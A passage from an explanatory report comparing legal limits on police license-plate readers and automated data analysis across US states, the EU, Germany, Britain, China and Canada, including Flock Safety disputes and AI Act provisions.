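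New Hampshire's plate-reader law was due to expire on January 1, 2027, and its official text still notes the repeal. State of New Hampshire's *HB1059* (2026) cancelled the repeal, and the governor signed it on May 28, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1059* (2026) record. NHPR's *As states seek to rein in Flock license plate cameras* (2026) reported that by September other states were treating the law as a model. Nobody knows how many crimes New Hampshire's police fail to solve because of the law, since no study has separated the value of instant alerts from the value of an archive of scans.

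Other states allow much more. The last column of this table assumes that cameras photograph a driver 3.5 times a day, as often as Norfolk's cameras photographed Lee Schmidt.

| State | How long police may keep most records | Sightings on file |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes | Almost always none |
| Connecticut, Virginia, Washington | 21 days | 74 |
| Kentucky | 90 days | About 320 |
| Arkansas | 150 days | About 530 |
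| Alabama | 5 years | About 6,400 |

Kentucky, Washington and Connecticut passed their laws in 2026. Kentucky police must also publish a written policy (BillTrack50, 2026). Critics called Washington's 21-day limit on keeping data too long, according to Ban the Cams' *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026). In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court treated police access to seven days of phone location records as a search, and Washington's limit is three times that long. California sets no limit for most agencies, which only have to publish how long they keep the data.

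Flock's new seven-day standard is stricter than every limit in the table except New Hampshire's, but the company can change it at any time, without the legislative vote needed to change a statute.

### Limiting the reasons for a search

Virginia's 2025 law is the most detailed of those discussed here. The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* lets police search plate records only to investigate a suspected crime under state or local law, or to look for people who are missing, endangered or involved in human trafficking. Police may also receive alerts about stolen cars and people with outstanding warrants, but they may not track anyone for protected speech. Deliberately searching the records for any other purpose is a misdemeanour, and prosecutors can't use evidence from a forbidden search.

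The officer must reasonably suspect that someone committed a crime, but doesn't need to suspect the driver. A detective investigating a burglary could therefore look up any car that seemed relevant. Washington's list is narrower in one respect, because it covers felonies and gross misdemeanours but not lesser offences.

Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has also barred police from using plate readers for immigration enforcement or to investigate reproductive or gender-affirming care that is legal in the state. Chen (2026) explains in *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws*, written for the state legislature, that the same limits apply to other public agencies.

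All such lists depend on officers giving their real reason. A filter that blocked the word "abortion" would have stopped the Texas sergeant who typed "had an abortion", but it would have let his search through if he had typed "missing person", which is how Flock later described it.

Oklahoma shows how little a restriction does if nobody enforces it. At a state House hearing in October 2025, Representative Tom Gann said that the law allowed plate readers only for checking whether drivers had insurance. Shena Burgess, a defence lawyer, said that police were breaking the law and that she had first noticed this through a Tulsa County deputy, according to the Oklahoma House's *Gann Studies License Plate Readers Impact on Privacy* (2025). Speakers suggested adding consequences for agencies that broke the law. The National Conference of State Legislatures lists no plate-reader statute for Oklahoma,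 perhaps because it doesn't count a law about uninsured drivers. Seven months after the hearing, a Tulsa County deputy ran the search for Melisa Kyle's car that Judge Hill later ruled unconstitutional.

### Keeping the data inside the state

California has one of the older bans on sharing plate data. Under *Civil Code section 1798.90.55*, a public agency may not "sell, share, or transfer" the data except to another public agency. Federal immigration agencies do not qualify, because a separate definition, quoted in the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Operations Manual*, covers only the state, its cities and counties, and their agencies. In a bulletin, the California Attorney General (2023) told police to make sure their agreements gave access only to state and local agencies.

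Sharing of plate data continued anyway. In October 2025, California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for sharing Flock data with federal agencies (City of Berkeley, 2026). That month, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted the data further (Virginia Mercury, *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states*, 2025).

On November 25, 2026, Daniel Javorsky and four other drivers sued Flock on behalf of everyone whose California data was open to federal or out-of-state agencies. They blame a national search tool that police in Mountain View, Los Altos and Ventura County allegedly found switched on without their approval, according to *Flock Safety class action alleges illegal sharing of license plate data* (Richards, 2026). They want at least $2,500 for each violation. No court has ruled on these claims. Flock says it turned the tool off for California agencies in 2025.

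The complaint also describes a way around the ban that would remain even if the tool were turned off. In April 2025, the California Highway Patrol allegedly searched 845 agencies' databases on ICE's behalf. ICE needed no login because a California officer ran the search. A ban on sharing with outside agencies is therefore weak without a list of permitted purposes. Virginia has both, so an officer there who ran a search solely for immigration enforcement would break the law even if she never shared a password.

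An audit by the Illinois secretary of state found in August 2025 that Flock had broken state law by letting Customs and Border Protection search Illinois plate data, again through the national tool. Flock paused its work with federal agencies that month, according to the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025).

Police departments may not know whether they are complying with the rules. In March 2026 a resident asked the police at the College of William & Mary, in Virginia, how they shared their Flock data. The police chief, Don Butler, passed the question to Flock, saying he wanted to be transparent and "make sure I tell them correctly". Several days later a Flock vice president sent him scripted questions and answers to forward to residents, but did not directly answer his question. Falayi (2026), in *Inside Virginia’s city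 halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests*, found the exchange in public records. A college spokesman said relying on Flock's experts for technical answers was standard practice. But Virginia police have to tell the state by April 1 each year which other agencies can search their data, so chiefs need to know the answer themselves.

### Audits, public logs and warrants

Virginia requires each search to have a username, a specific purpose and a case or call number, which rules out nonsense reasons such as "la la la la". Departments must audit themselves at least every 30 days and publish a yearly report that includes known misuse. The state police then send combined figures to the governor and legislature.

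Virginia exempts the audit logs from its freedom of information law, so the public can't check the searches. This is reasonable, since the logs contain the plates of suspects and victims. But logs released by other departments showed Marci Bakely that a police chief had been looking up her car. A Virginian in her position would have to rely on an audit by the stalker's own department. New Hampshire's attorney general can inspect any agency's readers and, if an agency repeatedly breaks the law, ask a court to ban it from using them. An outside check like that would be more useful against a corrupt chief than a monthly audit he controls.

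Neither state requires a warrant for a search. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice argues that abuse will continue until police need one, and that supervisors' approval and log reviews are no substitute. The deputy who searched a month of Kyle's travel was not investigating any reported crime, so a judge would probably have refused him a warrant. Requiring warrants would slow police down. Norfolk police ran about 315 searches a day, and if each warrant took half an hour to prepare, they would have needed nearly 160 hours of work a day. They would have run far fewer searches, but Norfolk's records are too vague to show how many of the 315 were useful, and so whether that would have been a loss.

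### What Flock and the police say

Flock responds that cities control their own data and that misuse shows up in its logs. It has promised case codes and offence settings that would make careless searches harder, but a city would still have to check a sample of searches against the case files.

Los Angeles police said in July 2026 that they would not renew their Flock contract, because its terms gave the company ownership of data collected in the city, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). An inspector general had also found that in two months the department investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. Negotiations were continuing in September. Virginia has dealt with the ownership problem by requiring every contract to make the data the police department's property.

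Flock also coaches police on answering critics. In a guide quoted by Falayi, the company tells them "you are not going to convince opponents" that the cameras aren't mass surveillance, and advises them to talk about local needs instead. It also says one recovered car can be worth more than a camera costs in a year. That is true at Norfolk's price of $2,500, but the recovery is a saving only if police would not have found the car anyway, and the best study found no detectable rise in the share of stolen cars recovered.

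### What cancelling changes

The Institute for Justice (2026) counted 284 local governments that cancelled plate-reader contracts or let them lapse between the start of 2025 and October 22, 2026. The count leaves out places that only paused their cameras or changed supplier, and it may be slightly too high because Newburgh, New York, appears twice. Tokson's November count of more than 80 is much lower, probably because it dates from before the summer. Common Dreams reported 82 cancellations since 2021, and The Record reported more than 90 in August alone. The 284 governments amount to only about one in 20 of the communities that Flock serves.

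Strict state rules have not ended residents' objections to plate readers. At least six Virginia local governments decided to drop their cameras in September and October 2026, more than a year after the state's law took effect. Massachusetts, which has no plate-reader statute, had 25 municipal cancellations in 18 months, according to Castellani (2026) in *State lawmakers look to put guardrails on Flock*. Wright (2026) reported in *Rhode Island has new rules for Flock cameras* that the standards proposed by Rhode Island's governor are voluntary for now.

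Some large cities and Republican governors have also limited or ended the use of plate readers. San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off its network of about 500 cameras, according to *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), published by the campaign site DeFlock The USA. In late August, Florida barred plate readers from state highways and Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock's. Plano, Texas, then disabled its cameras. Other cities, including Dunwoody, Georgia, have kept theirs, according to Lee's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (2026).

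Cameras sometimes keep recording after a city ends its contract. Eugene, Oregon, learned from a resident that Flock had switched a camera back on after police ordered it shut down. Some departments have unplugged or removed cameras themselves after Flock ignored their requests, according to *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026). Other cities have hired a competitor, but *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock* (Stanley, 2026) warns that this may not solve any of the privacy problems. Englewood, Colorado, cancelled Flock's cameras and also refused Axon's.

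Cancelling a plate-reader contract achieves less when neighbouring towns keep their cameras. The city of Newburgh ended its contract, but the surrounding town of Newburgh kept its cameras, so the database still records city residents who drive into the town. The effect of cancelling varies by driver. If Norfolk had removed its cameras, about 90% of Lee Schmidt's sightings across the region would have disappeared, but only 38% of Crystal Arrington's, because she mostly drove past other cities' cameras. Private cameras would also have stayed, and Virginia's law does not apply to owners who use theirs for purposes other than criminal justice.

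Cancelling a contract can still weaken the network for other cities. Richmond, Virginia, decided in October not to renew its contract, and its mayor said the cameras were "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using them. Flock had sold cities on access to their neighbours' cameras, so each city that leaves gives the remaining cities less reason to stay.

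## What limits apply in Europe, the United Kingdom and elsewhere?

Police in the European Union need a legal basis for everything they do with personal data, whether or not a court would call it a search. American judges hearing plate-reader cases must first decide whether the Fourth Amendment applies. A European judge can begin by asking whether a law allowed the police to photograph the plate, keep it and look it up, and whether the intrusion was proportionate to what the police hoped to gain. Drivers' protection varies because some European laws allow far more than others.

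### The police data directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* sets minimum rules that member states must write into their own police laws. It treats any information about a person who can be identified, even indirectly, as personal data, and gives location data as an example. The rules apply to collecting, storing, combining and looking up such data, so they cover a license plate that matches no hot list and a phone's location trace with no name attached.

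American agencies rely on the difference between buying phone locations and demanding them. That difference matters much less under the directive, because buying data counts as collecting it. A European police force that wanted Webloc would need a law allowing it to collect that kind of data. Intelligence services may face looser rules, because the directive doesn't cover national security.

The directive also applies purpose limitation to the police, who must collect data for specified purposes and may not use it in ways that conflict with them. They may reuse data for another policing purpose if a law authorises this and the reuse is necessary and proportionate, so a detective who wants to search stolen-car records for something else needs a law that allows it. Countries must also set time limits for deleting data or reviewing whether to keep it, but they can choose how long those limits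 are.

Some of its provisions address failures that investigators found in American programmes. Chicago gave possible gunmen and possible victims the same kind of score. European police must, as far as possible, keep data on suspects, victims and witnesses distinct. They must also separate facts from personal assessments. A computer may not by itself make a decision that seriously affects someone, unless a law allows it and the person can ask for a human to step in. This rule has little effect on most of the tools described so far, because an officer nearly always makes the final decision, even if he never disagrees with the software.

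People can ask a police force what data it holds about them and who has received it. A European in Marci Bakely's position could have asked about searches for her car, though countries may limit the answer to protect an investigation. She could also have complained to a data protection authority that is independent of the police.

### Plate readers in Germany

German judges have applied these ideas to plate readers more strictly than American judges have. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the plate-reader laws of Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein (*Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void*, 2008). The cameras compared passing plates with police lists, and the system immediately deleted the picture and the plate if there was no match. At the time, the judges thought the system did not interfere with the rights of drivers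 whose plates it deleted at once.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court changed its position ten years later in *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), a case about Bavaria. It held that reading a plate interferes with the driver's right to informational self-determination, the right to decide in principle how others use one's personal data, even if the plate matches nothing and the system deletes it immediately.

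An interference can still be lawful, but the state has to justify it. The judges considered plate reading less serious because a plate reveals less than a face and nothing happens to drivers without a match, according to a copy of the order published by GUARDINT, a research project on surveillance. They considered it more serious because of the number of drivers affected and the secrecy of the cameras. They accepted the secrecy but objected that Bavarian law did not require police to document their use of the system. They also required an objective reason for each operation, so police may not put up cameras just to see what they catch.

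German plate readers are therefore supposed to work much like New Hampshire's, issuing alerts without keeping a lasting archive. But police in Brandenburg kept plates from motorway cameras for long periods. This became widely known in 2019, when detectives looking for a missing Berlin girl disclosed sightings of a relative's car.

### Germany's sliding scale for police data analysis

The court's 2023 judgment on automated analysis matters more for platforms like Palantir's. Police in Hesse used a platform called hessenDATA thousands of times a year to search and link previously separate databases. Reuters' *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says* (2023) identified Palantir as the software's supplier. Hamburg had passed a law allowing similar analysis but had not yet used it. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-liberties group, brought the challenge.

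Hesse and Hamburg argued that investigators of terrorism and organised crime faced growing amounts of data in many formats and could not search it in time by ordinary means. The judges accepted this, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). They agreed that the software could find signs of serious crimes that police would otherwise miss, and that a less intrusive method would not work as well. But they held that both states' laws set too few limits on the software's use.

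In *Automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated the analysis as an intrusion separate from the original collection, because joining records can reveal things about a person that no single record contains. The court said the intrusion affects everyone whose data the software processes, including people who never appear in the results.

When police want to reuse data for a new purpose, the court asks whether they could lawfully collect it again for that purpose. If police tapped a phone to find a kidnapper, they could not reuse the recording to catch a shoplifter, because no judge would approve a tap for shoplifting. Officers can apply this test only if each record on the platform is labeled with how police obtained it.

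For the analysis itself, the court set a sliding scale. The more the software can reveal, the stronger the reason police need.

| What the law lets the software do | What police need |
|---|---|
| Build broad profiles from almost any data, by almost any method | An identifiable danger to something as important as life, physical safety or liberty |
| Less intrusive analysis, with limits on data and methods | An identifiable danger to something of considerable importance, or a weaker reason if the interest at stake is especially important |
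| Find only what officers could realistically find by hand, or only locate dangerous places without producing personal information | Respect for purpose limitation may be enough |

An identifiable danger exists when specific facts suggest what kind of harm is coming and who is likely to be involved, even if the details are unclear. A hunch or a general belief that drug couriers use a certain road is not enough.

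How intrusive an analysis is depends partly on the amount and type of data, the error rate, the risk of discrimination, and whether anyone can retrace the links the software makes. A parliament can therefore limit the software's data and methods so that police can use it more often, or allow a more powerful tool only for grave dangers. Hesse and Hamburg had done neither. Their laws allowed police to include data on witnesses and bystanders, use self-learning AI, look for statistical anomalies and predict how dangerous a person was.

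The court judged the laws by what they allowed, even though the software could not yet do all this. Judge Davis in Norfolk and Judge Lewis in Alabama took nearly the opposite approach and ruled only on what the cameras could already do. Under the German approach, police know the rule before they buy the next version of the software, but a court may strike down a law for a use that never happens.

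The bottom row of the table bears on whether AI creates a new kind of surveillance or only makes the old kind easier. The judges treated using software to speed up ordinary detective work as a mild intrusion, but only if officers could realistically have done the work without it. Using software to read 10,000 people's posts to find one suspect would not count as a mild intrusion.

The ruling did not ban Palantir's software. It covered only the two laws' provisions on preventing crimes, because the complaints about their provisions on averting dangers were inadmissible. The court voided Hamburg's provision immediately but let Hesse keep using its own until September 30, 2023. Until then, officers in Hesse had to suspect that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and expect similar ones to follow, explain this in writing each time, and leave out data from phone taps, home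 surveillance and undercover work.

Opponents and supporters of the software could both claim the judgment as a victory. That day, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, announced that he would draft a law for his state's new analysis system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). In May 2023, Germany's data protection authorities called on intelligence services as well as police to respect the judgment, in DSK's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023). Bavaria passed its law in 2024, and the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte filed a constitutional complaint against it in July 2025. That November, Baden-Württemberg passed a law allowing its police to use such a platform, after a long argument over whether to depend on an American company for it.

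### Software that nobody can check

European judges have also objected to risk scores that neither the person flagged nor a court can examine. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered a law that makes airlines hand over passenger records. Police units compare the records with databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The law required police to fix these criteria in advance, and the court held that this ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review, because a passenger who could not find out why the software had flagged him could not effectively challenge the result.

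The judges also noted the software's high error rate. When people checked the passengers it flagged in 2018 and 2019, at least five in six turned out to be false matches. The judgment concerns air passengers, but the same objection applies to the US Border Patrol's search for suspicious car journeys. The judgment doesn't clearly rule out a model that engineers train once, review and then leave unchanged.

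In the Netherlands, a welfare-fraud system called SyRI combined government records on work, taxes, housing, debts, benefits and other matters to flag people for investigation. The government refused to publish the risk model, and the law did not require it to notify the people flagged. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but without seeing the model they could not check whether it was sound or whether it singled out the poor or immigrant neighbourhoods where the government had used it. The government did not appeal.

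### What the AI Act bans

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits (text reproduced in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*). The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. It also does not cover forecasts about places, companies or administrative offences, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

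The word "solely" greatly narrows the ban. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, concludes that the Act does not entirely prohibit crime prediction. PredPol would be legal because it forecasts places. Los Angeles's points system for "Chronic Offenders" would probably escape the ban too, because analysts added up the points under rules written by people, which the Act does not count as AI.

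The ban should probably cover a list like Chicago's Strategic Subject List, especially for people whose arrests never led to a conviction, but this case is less clear. The list scored nearly 400,000 people without any officer first suspecting them of a particular crime, which suggests that the ban would apply. Chicago could reply that it used records of arrests and shootings, which are verifiable facts. An example from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk slightly supports this argument. In it, a system that picks possible suspects in a missing-child case, partly from the sex-offender register, is legal because it also relies on past crimes and other facts. But police in that example are investigating something that has already happened, while Chicago was forecasting shootings.

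Tools the ban does not cover may still count as "high-risk", which brings duties such as testing, logging and human oversight. The law-enforcement entries in *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) include systems that assess whether someone will offend, reoffend or become a victim, and systems that profile people during an investigation. In May, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to help police and suppliers work out which tools qualify.

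According to the Service Desk, crime maps that do not profile individuals are not high-risk, nor are plate readers looking for particular vehicles. It warns, however, that plate data can create risks later if someone can use it to reconstruct a person's travel. Software that flagged drivers for suspicious journeys would be more likely to count as high-risk, because the police data directive treats analysis of a person's movements as profiling. If the software labelled someone a likely smuggler based solely on those journeys, the ban might apply. Police could argue that the software flags cars rather than people, and the Court of Justice would have to decide whether to accept that distinction.

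The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for these uses, partly because technical standards were late. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A police force that installs a suspect-scoring tool in 2027 could therefore run it for more than two years without meeting these duties, though the directive and the ban would still apply.

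### Faces

The AI Act also bans using AI to create or expand face databases by copying pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. The Future of Privacy Forum lists four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply, including that the copying is untargeted. The wording covers building such a database, so it's less clear that it stops police from searching an existing one.

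Older privacy laws partly fill that gap. France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview AI €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and argues that European law does not apply to it, which makes the fines hard to collect. Regulators can more easily fine its customers, as Sweden's privacy regulator did in 2021 when it fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor after officers used Clearview without permission.

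Police may use live face recognition in public places only to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry at least four years in prison. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, a country must also pass its own law to allow these uses, and without one the ban is total.

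The ban covers only live scanning. The wrongful arrests in the United States followed searches of stored photographs. The Act treats such searches as high-risk, so its main safeguards against similar mistakes will not start until December 2027.

### Britain's year of plate records

Britain developed plate recognition, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court remarked in a 2008 judgment that Britain was probably using it on a larger scale than any other country. Britain's national system keeps records for up to 12 months. At the rate cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, photographed Lee Schmidt, 12 months of records would include about 1,280 sightings of one car.

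Britain has no statute specifically on plate readers. Police rely on their general powers, the Data Protection Act 2018 and national standards for police access. The Act carried the EU directive's rules into British law before Brexit. The standards limit who can search the records and allow searches of older ones only for more serious investigations, but no judge is involved in granting access.

The leading British case, *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), concerns live face recognition. South Wales Police used it to scan crowds in Cardiff and deleted the data of anyone who did not match a watch list. Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner who had been in two of those crowds, sued. The Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully because its policies left individual officers too much choice about whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras, and because it had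 never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The judges did not find the scanning itself disproportionate, so the force could resume it under tighter rules. Their objection to open-ended discretion could also apply to plate searches. However, the national standards already limit access, and it is uncertain whether a court would find those limits too loose.

In February 2025 Amnesty International reported in *Automated Racism* that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used crime prediction. Amnesty counted 32 forces that forecast crime by place and 11 that scored people. It wants crime prediction banned, arguing that the software reuses data from policing that already falls more heavily on Black and poor communities. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect forces to concentrate limited resources where people report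 the most crime.

As with PredPol, that reply is more convincing for burglary than for drug offences. Amnesty's count shows how widely forces have used these tools, but not how much the forecasts changed where officers went.

In August 2025 the UK government announced £4 million for prototypes of a predictive crime map of England and Wales, which it wants working by 2030. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a legal framework for face recognition and similar technologies, which police had been using under general laws.

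### China and Canada

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, resembles European law on paper. It requires state bodies to stay within their legal duties and collect no more data than those duties require. But they don't need people's consent to do so, and they don't have to tell people about the collection if that would interfere with their duties. Cameras in public places must serve public security, a purpose broad enough to cover the police platform in Xinjiang that flagged people for using too much electricity.

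Enforcement is the larger weakness. The law lets regulators fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover for serious violations, but a state body that breaks the law can expect an order from its superiors to correct the problem, and its officials may face discipline.

In February 2021 Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial regulators found that Clearview had broken the law by collecting billions of images of faces without consent. Four months later the federal commissioner found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had also broken the law by searching Clearview's database. He reasoned that a government body may not collect personal information from a company that had no right to collect it.

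The police disputed that they had a duty to check the legality of a supplier's data, but agreed to change their practices. Any agency that buys phone locations would have trouble following the commissioner's principle, because brokers often can't show that the phone's owner agreed to the sale. American agencies face no equivalent general rule.

### One search under three sets of rules

Suppose an officer with no reported crime in mind sees an out-of-area car and looks up a month of its movements, as the deputy in Tulsa County did with Melisa Kyle's car.

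| | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a month of records? | Normally not, because cameras delete plates without a match | Yes, up to a year | Often, depending on the state and the vendor |
| What does the officer need? | An identifiable danger, if courts treat the search like long-term observation | A policing purpose and permission under police standards | No warrant in most courts, but a warrant under Judge Hill's ruling |
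| What if he breaks the rules? | A judge weighs whether to exclude the evidence | Discipline or prosecution, though the evidence usually stays in | A judge may exclude the evidence, unless the officer acted in good faith |

The German officer would normally have no archive of plate photographs to search. If one did exist, the closest precedent is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Long-term observations involving the taking and recording of images* (2025). The court allowed police in North Rhine-Westphalia to watch and photograph people over a longer period only if there was at least an identifiable danger. A month of plate photographs is less detailed than a surveillance team's notes, so a German court might require somewhat less, but an unfamiliar plate would still not be enough.

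The British officer would find the records easily. He would probably be breaking data protection law, because the search must be necessary for police work and he had no crime to investigate, but the driver would have little chance of finding out. The officer would not need a reason to stop the car, since British police may stop any vehicle on the road. If he found drugs, a judge could exclude them as evidence only if using them would make the trial unfair, and British judges seldom do so for this kind of breach.

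Kyle might therefore have fared worse in Britain, despite its more detailed privacy laws, than in Oklahoma, where Judge Hill threw out the evidence against her. Another American driver would have lost a challenge to the plate search in a court that followed the majority of rulings.

The German rule protects drivers most reliably, for the same reason as New Hampshire's, but it also hinders investigations the most. A German detective who learns of a murder a week after it happened and has the plate number of a car seen outside the house usually cannot look up where the car went that night.
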